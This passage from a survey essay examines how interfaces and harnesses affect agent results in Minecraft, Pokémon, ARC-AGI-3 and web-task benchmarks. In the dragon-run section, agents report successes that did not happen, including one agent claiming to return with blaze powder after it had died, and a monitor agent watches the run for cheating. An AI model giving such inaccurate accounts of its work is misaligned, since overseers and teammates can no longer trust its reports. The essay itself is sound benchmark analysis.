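Mineflayer's block search also finds ore that no player could see. *OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that Voyager's mining routine scans every matching block within range, including blocks behind solid rock. The server sends each player's computer the contents of the surrounding terrain. The normal game draws only the surfaces in view, but Mineflayer reads the data directly.

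This is an unusually clear case of privileged information, because no human player, however skilled, could get it by looking. A sphere with a radius of 32 blocks contains about 137,000 blocks. A player digging a tunnel two blocks high through solid rock sees about eight new blocks per metre, and so would have to dig about 17 kilometres to check that many. In practice a player finds iron long before that, but diamonds are much rarer.

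*Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows roughly how much it helps to know where the ore is. Fresh agents had to find and mine iron, diamond or gold in a world that an earlier agent had explored, and some of them inherited that agent's memory. Without the memory, 1 of 12 attempts succeeded, and with the full memory, 11 of 12 did. Agents whose inherited memory stopped before the discovery of the ore did no better than agents with none, so the useful part was the location. The comparison with Mineflayer is loose, since its search in Voyager reached only 32 blocks and an inherited memory can describe ore much farther away. Still, the experiment suggests that finding the ore is a large part of the difficulty of mining it.

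### Voyager in 2023

Voyager ran on GPT-4, which at the time accepted only text through its programming interface. GPT-4 proposed the next task, wrote a program for it and used the player's status to check whether the program had worked. If not, it received the error messages and tried again, up to four times. Voyager saved the programs that worked in a library, and later programs could call them.

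In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager discovered 63 kinds of item, 3.3 times as many as the alternatives in the comparison. It made iron tools in all three of its runs and diamond tools in one. ReAct and Reflexion, two simpler designs for language-model agents, played through the same library and never made even a wooden tool. So even with the library's commands, an agent still had to choose tasks in a sensible order and fix its own programs, and Voyager's design helped GPT-4 do both.

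Wang, Xie and colleagues chose not to compare Voyager with agents that play from the screen. They wrote that the comparison would not be like for like because Voyager relied on Mineflayer's high-level commands. They wanted to see how far GPT-4 could keep learning, and they left perception and motor control aside.

The interface also affected which tasks Voyager attempted. The instructions for proposing tasks ruled out building, placing and planting, because checking the result, such as whether four torches are in place, requires looking at the screen. Voyager did build a house and a portal, but with help from people who looked at the structure and told it what to fix, or who broke the job into smaller steps. Its score therefore doesn't measure how well it does the tasks that the interface made hardest.

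### Taking the routines away

Yuan and colleagues removed Voyager's ready-made routines for mining, crafting, smelting and killing because they wanted to measure which skills agents can acquire, and a routine like `mineBlock` gives the agent a skill from the start. They also made the agents' text description of the view more realistic, so that a hill hides whatever is behind it.

But their agents could still search for blocks, use the route planner and collect a small batch of blocks with one call. The example code for *mineflayer collectblock*, the plugin that does the collecting, finds a block and fetches it in two calls, so an agent that can program could rebuild most of `mineBlock` in a few lines.

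The agents ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model, and played for 30 in-game days at hard difficulty. The game paused while the model generated a response. Among agents with no memory from one day to the next, 16 of 30 made diamond tools. With OpenKAGE, a system that lets three agents share notes and programs, 24 of 30 did. Six of these agents also obtained obsidian, the rock needed for a portal, and four used a portal to enter the Nether, a second, more dangerous world. By day 30, each agent could use about 132 programs, such as one that dug a staircase-shaped tunnel, and had written about 44 of them itself.

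Yuan and colleagues also re-ran Voyager without its routines, and only 1 of 30 agents made diamond tools. The missing routines alone cannot explain this result, because agents with no memory at all did far better under the same restrictions. Voyager's first task was also fixed in advance and could fail repeatedly without the routines. The model and several settings differed from 2023, so a comparison with the 2023 results would not isolate Voyager's interface gap.

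A capable agent can replace a routine that bundles several steps by writing its own, but it cannot write a program that locates blocks hidden behind rock unless the interface supplies the data. Removing the routines while keeping the block search therefore tests programming skill but leaves most of the privileged information available.

### Four agents and a dragon

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, October 2026) describes a run in which four agents were put into a newly generated world to defeat the Ender Dragon. All four were copies of a general-purpose coding agent from Google DeepMind, and each controlled one player. They had Mineflayer with its route planner, the game's chat and a shared memory, but no routines like Voyager's and no human help during the run. The game was set to Easy difficulty, at which monsters do less damage.

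The agents received one paragraph of instructions about the game, which allowed any means within the rules and left them to divide the work. They also received the same general instructions as in the agent's other work, which were to check the result of each action, build reusable tools, record lessons for the team and report honestly. A fifth agent watched for cheating and reported none.

Each agent acted by writing a program, such as one that walks to a given spot and mines every iron ore within 16 blocks. The median program ran for 33.5 seconds, which at 20 actions a second is 670 keyboard-and-mouse actions for a single decision. The game did not pause while the agents thought, and each player had a program running only about 40% of the time.

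The team lit a portal to the Nether after 1 hour and 42 minutes, and by the two-hour mark it also had diamonds and iron tools. The agents then needed materials from two kinds of monster, and took more than six hours to bring one of these, blaze powder, back from the Nether. One agent burned to death while carrying twelve portions of it.

The two materials combine into an Eye of Ender, which flies towards the nearest portal to the dragon's world when a player throws it. One agent threw two of them from different places, recorded their positions every 50 milliseconds and calculated where the two flight paths would cross. The estimate was 43 metres from the portal room, which was 1.3 kilometres from the team's village. The agents opened the portal after 13 hours and 17 minutes.

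The fight took nearly 14 more hours, and the dragon killed the agents 69 times. About 21 hours into the run, one agent worked out that crystals on top of ten tall pillars were healing the dragon. The team needed another 4 hours and 40 minutes to destroy them all, and the dragon died 39 minutes later. The whole run took 27 hours and 14 minutes and used 2,783 programs, 22% of which ended in an error. The agents died 605 times, or once per agent every 11 minutes. The model cost about $520 to use at introductory list prices.

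The first limitation Faldor and colleagues list is the interface. The Mineflayer library gave the agents an exact record of nearby blocks and creatures, including blocks behind rock, and planned routes that a human player has to work out by eye. It also gave them the dragon's internal state. The agents read the number of its current behaviour phase and made it a rule to approach only when it was perched. Faldor and colleagues concede that playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse "remains much harder".

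Two hobby projects had also reported dragon kills. In one, a single Claude Opus 5 agent used 37 high-level tools made for Minecraft. The other used a fixed world on Peaceful difficulty, a setting that removes most hostile monsters. Faldor and colleagues claim only that their agents were the first to kill the dragon using the standard library, without tools or scouted worlds supplied by people.

### Playing from the screen

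Agents that play from the screen have not got as far, and until recently they needed a lot of training on games. OpenAI's Video PreTraining (2022) learned to use the keyboard and mouse from online videos of people playing, and it crafted diamond tools. DreamerV3 (*Nature*, 2025) collected diamonds without human examples, using reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). However, its version of the game reduced crafting to single commands.

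*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, which learned from recorded play to predict how the game responds to each action, then practised on those predictions instead of in the game. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds after learning only from recordings, and it did so with a hundredth of the data used by the comparable agent from Video PreTraining. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, also from 2025, trained on many 3D games with a keyboard and mouse. Its developers tested it on Minecraft tasks excluded from its training.

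In 2026, general-purpose models began to make progress playing from images. Su and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra an image at each step, along with some text or structured data about the game. Without a lasting memory, it reached an average of 6.3 of the 10 milestones on the way to a diamond and 6.3 of the 24 on the way to the dragon. With a memory that stored past images, notes and reusable procedures from its own play, it reached all 10 diamond milestones and 16 of the 24 dragon milestones.

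When Su and colleagues removed the stored images, GPT-6 Astra's dragon score fell from 16 to 9.7. One Minecraft agent had planned to go back and eat a sheep it had seen on a hillside, but when it enlarged an old picture of the animal, it found that it was a wolf. On EmbodiedBench's household chores, by contrast, GPT-4o did as well without images.

The difference between reaching 16 milestones and killing the dragon can't be attributed to the interface alone, because the models and the limits on the length of play also differed, and one agent played where four had worked together. Dying also set the agent back further in Su and colleagues' tests, because it erased the agent's changes to the world, whereas the Gemini team kept its portals and bridges. *MC-EvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that improve with experience, makes such comparisons easier to judge by reporting how large an agent's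 actions are when it plays through a programming interface.

### Walking by sight

*Mine Odyssey* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) isolates navigation, one of the tasks that Mineflayer automates. Its agents visit a list of destinations in Minecraft copies of 30 real locations, including the White House and Midtown Manhattan. They see screenshots and a map, and move with commands such as turning to a heading or walking forward for two seconds. They can also use the keyboard and mouse. Cao and colleagues switched off automatic route planning, and the game keeps running while the model is thinking.

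GPT-6 Astra completed 85.6% of the 180 tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 73.9%. Claude Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5, completed 50.6% at its highest setting. The best open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, completed 23.9%. In the White House, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash circled the same few rooms beside a blocked passage for 142.7 minutes, until it ran out of steps. GPT-6 Astra turned back from the same place and found a way round in 2.4 minutes.

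DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also made diamond tools in 24 of 30 cases with OpenKAGE. The tasks are too different for the two scores to measure a gap, but the diamond-tool score could be misleading on its own. A reader who saw only that score would be unlikely to guess that the model fails about nine in ten of the tasks set inside buildings.

Cao and colleagues also restored some of the model's missing help by displaying its exact position and a small local map, and by making destination markers visible from any distance. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate rose from 23.9% to 30.0%, a true interface gap of 6.1 points. In another test, they painted a planned route on the ground as a green trail with arrows and left the walking to the agent. This lowered its success rate by 2.8 points. Mineflayer's route planner both finds a path and walks it, and the walking seems to help this model more.

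The strongest models have closed much of this part of the gap. They can find their way through an unfamiliar building from screenshots, which would have been unlikely a year earlier. However, Cao and colleagues' tasks include no monsters, mining or crafting, and the movement commands still require less fine control than a keyboard and mouse.

### What the dragon run tested

The Gemini run is strong evidence that agents can pursue a plan for more than a day. The team needed thousands of programs, and 22% of programs ended in an error. At that rate, thirteen programs in a row would all run without an error only about 4% of the time. The team won because the agents kept noticing and repairing failures. When one agent's program reported a success that had not happened, the agent retracted the claim two minutes later. Another agent reported that it was returning with blaze powder one second after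 it had burned to death, and a teammate pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. The failed teams in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* mostly did not use such evidence.

The run also tested programming. The agents wrote 42 helper functions that stayed available between programs, including one that keeps a player afloat in water. All four agents wrote programs containing a fix for a fault in the library's crafting command, 655 programs in total. The interface supplied none of this, and the agents' inability to see is not a reason to dismiss the result.

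Some reservations are unrelated to the interface. This was a single run, so we don't know how often the same team would win. The model's training data also included a great deal about Minecraft. And unlike a destroyed physical robot, a dead player returns to life at its bed, so the team could continue through 605 deaths, losing little more than time and dropped items with each one.

The run did not test whether the agents could find, recognise and reach things by sight. The search for buried ore may have mattered less than one would expect, since the team had its diamonds within two hours and spent the other 25 on later stages, but exact positions and automatic routes helped throughout. The interface may also have held the agents back. On the screen, a bright beam connects a crystal to the dragon while the dragon heals, and a human player would probably notice this in the first fight. The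 agents, which were reading text, took more than seven hours after opening the portal to work it out.

How much the result is inflated depends on the target setting. Faldor and colleagues compare the run to long software projects and office work, where an agent can often read exact data and act through code. Mineflayer is a reasonable stand-in for that kind of work. The run is much weaker evidence about a robot in a mine, or about an agent that has to operate a program through the screen alone.

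Part of the gap would be easy to measure. Some Minecraft servers already hide buried ore from players' computers to prevent cheating with modified versions of the game. If Faldor and colleagues repeated the run several times on such a server, with the same model, commands and goal, the change in the results would show how much seeing through rock had helped the agents. They could then remove the route planner and let the agents try to write their own.

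## Pokémon and other video games: how much the harness does

The early Pokémon games are role-playing games for Nintendo's hand-held consoles. The player walks between towns on a map of square tiles, catches creatures, trains them in turn-based battles and earns a badge from each of eight gym leaders. The games suit a slow player because little happens until the player presses a button. A person needs about 25 hours to finish one. Anthropic presented Pokémon Red as a test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and within months models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were playing live on the streaming site Twitch.

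Unlike most of the Minecraft agents, these models saw the screen and pressed buttons, but they also received information from the game's memory. The games ran in emulators, programs that imitate the console and let other software read that memory. The developers used this access to tell the models things they had trouble seeing. A viewer who didn't know this could easily think a run tested whether a model could play as a person does.

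### What Claude and Gemini received

By April 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had got nearly twice as far as Claude, using about 68,000 actions to Claude's 215,000. Bradshaw (2025) compared the two harnesses in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* and concluded that nobody could tell from these runs which model played better.

| Part of the harness | Claude's run | Gemini's run |
|---|---|---|
| Game memory | Key facts, as text | Key facts, as text |
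| Screenshot | Overlay with coordinates and marks on blocked tiles | Overlay with more detailed text labels |
| Map | None | A small map in text form |
| Finding paths | A tool that walks to any reachable tile on the screen | Mostly the model itself, later with a second copy of Gemini that worked out routes |
| Notes | Saved text and automatic summaries | Saved text and automatic summaries |
| Critic | A second copy of Claude that looks for common mistakes | A second copy of Gemini that does the same |

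Most of what the harnesses read from memory was visible to a human player, on the screen or in a menu. This information was less privileged than the location of ore behind solid rock, but it still meant the models didn't have to read the screen, which both did badly.

Even someone who knows both harnesses well can't easily say which gave more help. Bradshaw thought Claude arguably had the better path tool. A commenter on his post disagreed because Claude's tool reached only tiles on the screen, so Claude still had to work out how to get around a long wall. Gemini's second copy could plan a route across half a map if Gemini had already explored it.

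Gemini's harness also kept changing during the run. Its developer, a software engineer who goes by Joel Z and doesn't work for Google, added the route planner in mid-April, which got Gemini through a maze where it had been stuck. He asked viewers not to treat the stream as a benchmark. When a Reddit user asked why Gemini had done so much better than Claude, he attributed the difference to the harness.

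### Hours and steps

Gemini 2.5 Pro went on to finish Pokémon Blue twice, first in 813 hours and then in 406.5. OpenAI's GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps, using a third harness. Gemini 3 Pro later completed a game in 173 hours, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road, the last cave before the final battles. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) list most of these results in *The PokeAgent Challenge* and argue that they can't be meaningfully compared because the games, harnesses and criteria differ.

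Step counts are hard to compare partly because a step can cover different amounts of play. To cross a town 40 tiles wide, a model that presses one button per step needs 40 steps, while a model with a path tool might need one. Step counts can differ this way even within one harness. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run* (2026), the blogger qingze allowed models up to five button presses per turn. Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.3, Claude Opus 4.8 never went above three, and a small Qwen model pressed a single button 60% of the time.

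Hours have a different fault. They include the time the model spends thinking, so a faster server shortens the run without improving play. In a competition that Karten and colleagues organised, every team played the same part of the same game, but steps and hours ranked the teams differently. The team that used the fewest steps, 649, came fifth by time, and the fastest team used 1,608 steps.

Nearly all the public runs were also single attempts, and bad luck can add days to a run. Gemini once failed a section of the game because its bag was full when it needed to take an item. Bradshaw estimated that a rigorous comparison would take at least ten full playthroughs and perhaps a year, by which time there would be new models to test. So the 406.5 hours can't be ranked against GPT-5's 6,470 steps, and even Gemini's halving of its own time may be due as much to a finished harness or luck as to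 better play.

### Fifty actions to find the stairs

The game opens in the hero's bedroom, which has a bed, a plant and a staircase in the far right corner. In *Research Notes* (2025), an anonymous friend of Bradshaw describes putting Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 into this room with nearly identical harnesses, based on simple code that Anthropic's David Hershey had released. The models usually walked straight to the bed or the plant and identified it as the stairs, then wandered for 50 to 70 actions until they stepped on the real stairs more or less by accident. o3 went directly to the staircase on one try, but on another it spent hundreds of actions mistaking the bed for the stairs.

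The harness gave the models considerable help. It painted blocked tiles red, free tiles cyan and people maroon. Without the colours, the models could not tell where they could walk and would try to go through walls. The harness also supplied a line of text, read from the game's memory, that named the current location. Models without this line made up a location and acted on it. Some models with it rejected it as wrong until the instructions sternly told them to trust it.

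Poor vision explains much of this, though probably not all. The friend also replaced the screenshot with a map of blocked tiles read directly from the game's memory, and none of the models could turn it into a usable map of the area. They failed on any route more complicated than a straight line. People watching the stream couldn't see this weakness in Claude because its path tool let it pick a tile and arrive there.

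A single failure of perception could also decide a whole run. At several points the player has to cut down a particular small tree, and Claude could rarely tell it from the ordinary trees around it. *Research Notes* suggests that this may be the only reason Gemini got further. In the formula from the first section, one action with a success rate near zero brings the success rate of the whole chain near zero, however good the other actions are. The gain from a harness that labels the tree can then look like a large advance in the model's ability.

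### One harness for five models

Karten and colleagues tried to measure the model and the harness separately. They describe any Pokémon agent by five features: how the harness presents the state of the game, which tools it offers, how it handles memory, what feedback it gives, and whether the model was trained further for the task. Researchers can then hold the harness fixed and change the model, or hold the model fixed and change the harness.

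The task is to reach and beat the first gym leader in Pokémon Emerald, passing 15 milestones on the way. The game keeps running while the model thinks. Agents get the screen image and some data about their own team, such as levels and health, but no data about obstacles, items or puzzles. The organisers' harness adds a path-finding program, a searchable knowledge base, and helper agents that handle battles, solve gym puzzles, review mistakes and check whether a goal has been met.

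With this harness, all five models in the comparison finished. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. Average human players needed 1 hour 22 minutes. Without a harness, leading models completed effectively 0% of the task. They wandered, repeated failed actions and got stuck in dialogue loops.

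A fall from 100% to 0% is about as large as an effect can be, but it reflects the harness as a whole. A model without a harness has no path finder and no memory of what it did ten minutes ago, and the lack of memory alone would be enough to ruin a run of several thousand steps. In a third condition, Karten and colleagues ran models in commercial programming harnesses, such as Claude Code and Codex CLI, which manage long conversations but have no features specific to Pokémon. These agents did better than the bare models but tended to lose track of their progress in the game. So general-purpose memory wasn't enough for the models of early 2026, and something in the game-specific parts mattered. Finding out which part would require removing them one at a time.

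Using the same harness for every model also doesn't make a ranking neutral, as the reversal between Kimi K3 and Qwen in the first section's desktop tests showed. A harness tuned on one company's models may suit those models best.

### Screenshots and buttons in 2026

A harness with perception, memory and planning modules stopped being a prerequisite for any progress within months of Karten and colleagues calling it one. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red with a harness that no longer had a critic or many of its earlier visual hints, but had new tools for zooming in on the screen and storing pictures. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, from raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the game. Earlier Claude models had struggled with the same game even with additional tools.

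Anthropic didn't publish the number of steps, the cost or the number of attempts, so qingze built a harness to match the description. Each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and could press buttons or rewrite the notes. Every 20 turns, it replaced the history with a summary. The game ran in real time, in a fan-made Chinese translation. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. It bumped into a ledge early on, worked out that the player can jump down ledges but not up them, wrote this in its notes and had no more trouble with them.

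That is strong evidence for the early part of the game, and such tests are rare. Before building the harness, qingze examined nine well-known open-source ones. Some were described as showing the model only the screen but read its coordinates from memory every turn, and in one the screenshot never reached the model. Only one of the nine gave the model just screenshots, and it stopped after 100 turns.

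*SPEEDRUNBENCH* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) compares models from different companies. The benchmark uses nine games and scores agents on how quickly they finish. In its online setting, the agent receives a screenshot of the current frame and replies with one controller input or a short sequence of them. All the models run in the same open-source coding harness, OpenCode. The Pokémon results up to the first badge were as follows (the minutes assume the console's rate of about 60 frames a second).

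| Player | Frames | Minutes of play | Multiple of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human world record | about 40,435 | 11 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 45 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 | 79 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 133 | 11.8 |

Kimi K3, an open-weight model, never got past the opening errands. A world record is a demanding standard because the people who set it have practised the route for years, and an ordinary competent player could also be four times slower. Three models reached the badge through a coding harness, the kind in which models got lost in Pokémon Emerald at the start of the year. The games differ, but this result points in the same direction as Anthropic's.

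### A map from training

In Fable 5's reasoning, qingze found that the model had described events before they happened, though its instructions told it to ignore its memories of Pokémon. Just after choosing its first creature, it wrote down which one its rival was about to pick and that a battle would follow. It also noted the errand that makes up the next part of the game, including the city, the person to see and the object to collect, 141 turns before it received the object.

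The harness provided no map, but the model had already learned the game's rough layout. Newer models have improved since 2025 because they can see the screen well enough to connect it with what they have learned, not because they have learned more about the game. In the 2025 trials, all three models had learned that Professor Oak first appears in the grass north of the starting town, but they still spent hundreds of actions trying to get his assistant to behave like him.

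The knowledge does limit what we can infer from the run about an unfamiliar program or building. Fujinuma and colleagues paired Pokémon with Tuxemon, a much less famous open-source game of the same kind, and asked ten models to speed up a complete, working sequence of inputs. Every model produced at least one faster version on Pokémon. On Tuxemon, four models never produced a faster version that still reached the gym, although two others improved it by about 6% and 7%, more than any model managed on Pokémon. A model's rank on one game barely predicted its rank on the other.

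### The same game with more or less help

The clearest evidence about interfaces comes from studies that vary the assistance models get and hold everything else fixed. VideoGameBench (2025) gave models the raw screen of commercial games in real time. The best model completed 0.48% of the benchmark, and models scored between 0 and 0.9% on Pokémon Crystal, according to qingze. In a companion version that pauses while the model thinks, the best score was 1.6%. Slow responses therefore hurt performance, but even with the pause, models stayed near the beginning of the games. With scores this close to zero, the comparison can't show how much a pause would help a model that was able to play.

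StarBench (2025) tests agents on eight fights from the role-playing game *Honkai: Star Rail* with two interfaces. In one, the agent gets only screenshots and has to produce clicks and key presses. In the other, text recognition reads the screen for it, and object detectors turn an intended action, such as using a certain attack, into the right click. Under direct control, the models had serious trouble turning what they saw into correct inputs, which is the grounding problem from the first section. *GameWorld* also offers a choice of raw controls or named actions, but the effect of the interface can be measured only by testing the same model with both, since a difference between two groups of models could also come from the models themselves.

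Fujinuma and colleagues varied the number of free attempts and found a much larger effect. In their offline setting, the agent edits a complete list of button presses without watching the game, and a program replays the list and reports whether the run reached the goal and in how many frames. They started several models from the same slow run through a level of SuperTux, an open-source game in the style of Super Mario, and gave each 200 turns.

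With one replay per turn, DeepSeek-V4-Pro cut the run from 9,498 frames to 9,428. When it could test up to 200 versions per turn before submitting one, it cut the run to 1,847 frames, within 7% of the human record. The other three models also finished in a quarter or less of their earlier times. The model, level and controls were the same in both conditions, but the first allowed 200 replays and the second allowed up to 40,000.

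A game that restarts perfectly is a form of error recovery that the test provides, though few people would think to list it as part of the interface. This is fair help for speedrunning, because human record holders also practise a level thousands of times, but it would be misleading for a task that an agent gets to attempt only once.

### Games without a walkthrough

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, removes the advantage of having read about the game. It consists of 135 small, hand-designed turn-based games that come without instructions, so the agent has to work out the controls, the rules and what counts as winning. The efficiency score for each level is the number of actions that people needed divided by the number that the agent used, squared. An agent that needs ten times as many actions as people do gets 1% for the level.

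When the benchmark opened in March 2026, the foundation barred harnesses built for it from the official leaderboard and gave them a separate, unverified one. This was reasonable, because a harness can help greatly on one game and not at all on another. Researchers hired by the foundation had built harnesses using three of the public games, and the foundation then tested them on other games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0.0% on another. The harness contained its builders' ideas about how to play, which happened to fit the first game.

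ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports official May scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In the 160 recorded attempts it examines, the models usually noticed what an action did but failed to build a rule from it, so the main difficulty was seldom visual. In one game, Opus 4.7 had learned by its sixth step how to turn a bucket and how to dip it in paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target picture. In another, it won the first level in 37 actions with a false theory about clicking, then failed the second, which required the true rule. Both models also kept mistaking the games for familiar ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout.

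In the 2025 Pokémon runs, models knew the rules but couldn't see the stairs. An overlay that labelled every object would presumably have helped much less in ARC-AGI-3, where models saw the pieces but didn't know the rules.

Scores then rose very quickly. Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the model's developer has built for long tasks, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense the conversation when it gets long. The scores also depend on how much reasoning the model does.

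| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The harnesses differ in how much of its own reasoning the model can remember, not in how much of the game it sees or how strong its moves are. On the Standard harness, where the model remembers less, more reasoning makes up for some of the loss. At maximum effort, the Provider Adapter also cost less, about $17,000 compared with $26,000, presumably because the model didn't have to work out the same things again every turn.

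Anyone who deploys GPT-6 Astra can use the developer's memory features, which contain no advice about these games, so the higher score does not seem inflated. The Standard score is too low as an estimate of how the model performs with those features. It remains useful for comparing models from different companies under equal conditions, which is ARC Prize's stated purpose for it.

ARC Prize's current policy is to report results from the two harnesses separately and label them. By default it adds no tools such as code execution, and it promises to declare any exception. However, its summary table, *Results*, has a single column for ARC-AGI-3 with no harness label. The latest figures there are 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. The entry for GPT-6 is 99.95%, in line with its Provider Adapter result, so comparing these numbers with the May scores may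 mean comparing different harnesses. Even on the Standard harness alone, the best score rose from under 1% to 62.7% in about four months. Cheaper models remained far behind, with Claude Haiku 5.5 scoring 2.82% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.81% in October.

### Tools that the model makes itself

People who defend high scores achieved with elaborate harnesses sometimes argue that the agent could have built the tools itself. A human player gets credit for drawing a map on squared paper, and a model should likewise get credit for tools it builds. In 2025, a commenter on Bradshaw's post proposed testing this by giving a model the game, the emulator and a programming environment and letting it work around its own limitations. Bradshaw doubted that the models of the time could do it, because they didn't seem to understand their own flaws.

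The trials that spring support him. In *Research Notes*, the models were allowed to draw maps in text, but these had inconsistent coordinates and pointed the wrong way, and probably did more harm than good. Gemini therefore couldn't have made the map in its harness itself, and it would have been a mistake to credit the model with it. Gemini wrote much of its harness's code, but Joel Z decided what to build.

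By September 2026 the reply had become much stronger. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model write and run code in a closed environment. For each game, the model wrote its own programs to read the board, track the state of play and search for a solution. In a maze with guards, which nobody had told it about, it first wrote a program to find paths, then one for combat and one for guards on patrol, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. The Minecraft team that killed the dragon had also built up helper functions during its run.

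ARC Prize nevertheless treats the PRO-LONG results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline could not run code and did not even have a notepad. That rule is right for comparing the model with those people, but it is too strict for predicting what a deployed agent can do, since such an agent will usually be able to run code. The choice of rule makes little difference here, because GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter and no code.

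Other cases are harder to classify. The winners of Karten and colleagues' competition had a language model divide the route through Pokémon Emerald into smaller goals and write a script for each. They then trained a small neural network to imitate the scripts, and improved it by trial and error in the game. The resulting agent finished in 40 minutes and 13 seconds, half the time of an average human player. A model wrote the first version of every skill, but people designed the procedure, and the training required a game that they could restart at will. The 40 minutes also exclude the preparation, which would count toward the time of an agent that had to build the same tools during its attempt.

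As with the hidden ore in Minecraft, what an agent can build for itself also depends on the data it can access. With a screenshot and a way to run code, it can write a path finder if it identifies the walls correctly from the image, but it can't get its exact position without access to the game's memory. The proposal to hand over the emulator would have given it that access, and a capable programmer could then have rebuilt most of the 2025 harnesses without looking at the screen. Whether that counts as cheating depends on the target setting, because an agent on an ordinary computer can often read files and memory as well as the screen, while a robot in an unfamiliar house has no equivalent data to read.

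## Computer use: element lists, screenshots and command lines

The same office software often offers all three levels from the calendar errand in the first section, so researchers can give one model the same task at different levels and compare its scores. Experiments with robots and games have seldom allowed such a clean comparison.

Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) made the most tightly controlled comparison of this kind in *ComponentBench*, a set of 2,910 short tasks on web pages. Each task tests one of 97 types of component, such as a date picker, a slider or a table with filters, and each type has 30 tasks. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote the task descriptions and Claude Code built the pages. A person then carried out every task twice, which exposed any that didn't work. That person needed a median of two actions and an average of 4.8 seconds per task. Tasks this short require almost no planning, so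 the scores mostly reflect how reliably an agent carries out a plan.

### The invoice table

One page shows three small tables that look alike, named Orders, Invoices and Payouts. The agent has to filter the Invoices table to show only late payments in euros. A program passes the agent only if the Invoices table has both filters, the other two tables have none, and the agent has clicked the Apply button for Invoices.

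Guan and colleagues ran the tasks through four interfaces:

- Accessibility tree: the agent gets a screenshot and a text list of the page's elements, and acts by giving an element's number. It still has to pick the right one of three similar sets of filters.
- Numbered marks: the screenshot has a number drawn on every element that the agent can use. The agent has to read the picture, but it never has to estimate a position.
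- Pixels: the agent gets only the plain screenshot and acts by giving coordinates. It has to find the filter, click it, find "Late" in the menu that opens, and hit the Apply button of the middle table instead of a neighbour's.
- Browser-Use: a separate open-source framework supplies a screenshot, data from the page's code and a wider range of tools.

The first three run in the same harness and differ only in what the agent sees and how it refers to a target. Browser-Use is not strictly comparable because one step can contain up to four actions, so the 20-step limit allows it up to 80 actions, compared with 20 for the other three. Guan and colleagues also converted each model's usual coordinate format into screen positions, which should rule out the kind of formatting error that stopped Qwen in the first section's desktop tests.

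### One gap for each model

The success rates, in per cent, were as follows. The last column subtracts the score with pixels from the score with the accessibility tree.

| Model | Browser-Use | Accessibility tree | Numbered marks | Pixels | Tree minus pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.2 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 85.4 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 87.0 | 83.1 | 78.5 | 48.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.4 | 81.5 | 77.0 | 83.8 | −2.3 |
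| GPT-5.4 mini | 85.8 | 79.1 | 74.7 | 77.1 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 87.4 | 77.7 | 73.5 | 63.3 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 78.8 | 77.0 | 54.4 | 50.5 | 26.5 |

Without the element list, GPT-5 mini loses 34 points, Gemini 3 Flash loses 4, and GPT-5.4 gains 2. The average gap across the six models is 13 points. Subtracting 13 points from each accessibility-tree score to predict the pixel score would be roughly correct for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but wrong by 9 to 21 points for the other five. The gap depends on both the model and the interface, so a discount measured on one model can't safely be applied to another.

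The interface also changes the ranking of models. GPT-5 mini came second with the accessibility tree and last with pixels. Its successor, GPT-5.4 mini, scored 4 points lower with the tree but 28 points higher with pixels. A benchmark that offered only the accessibility tree would have shown the slight decline but not the large improvement.

GPT-5.4 does better with the screenshot alone than with the accessibility tree and the screenshot together. The cause must be either the long text list or the requirement to act through element numbers. Guan and colleagues suggest something similar for the numbered marks, which lowered GPT-5.4's score by nearly 7 points compared with the plain screenshot. For a model that already clicks accurately, the marks may mainly clutter the picture.

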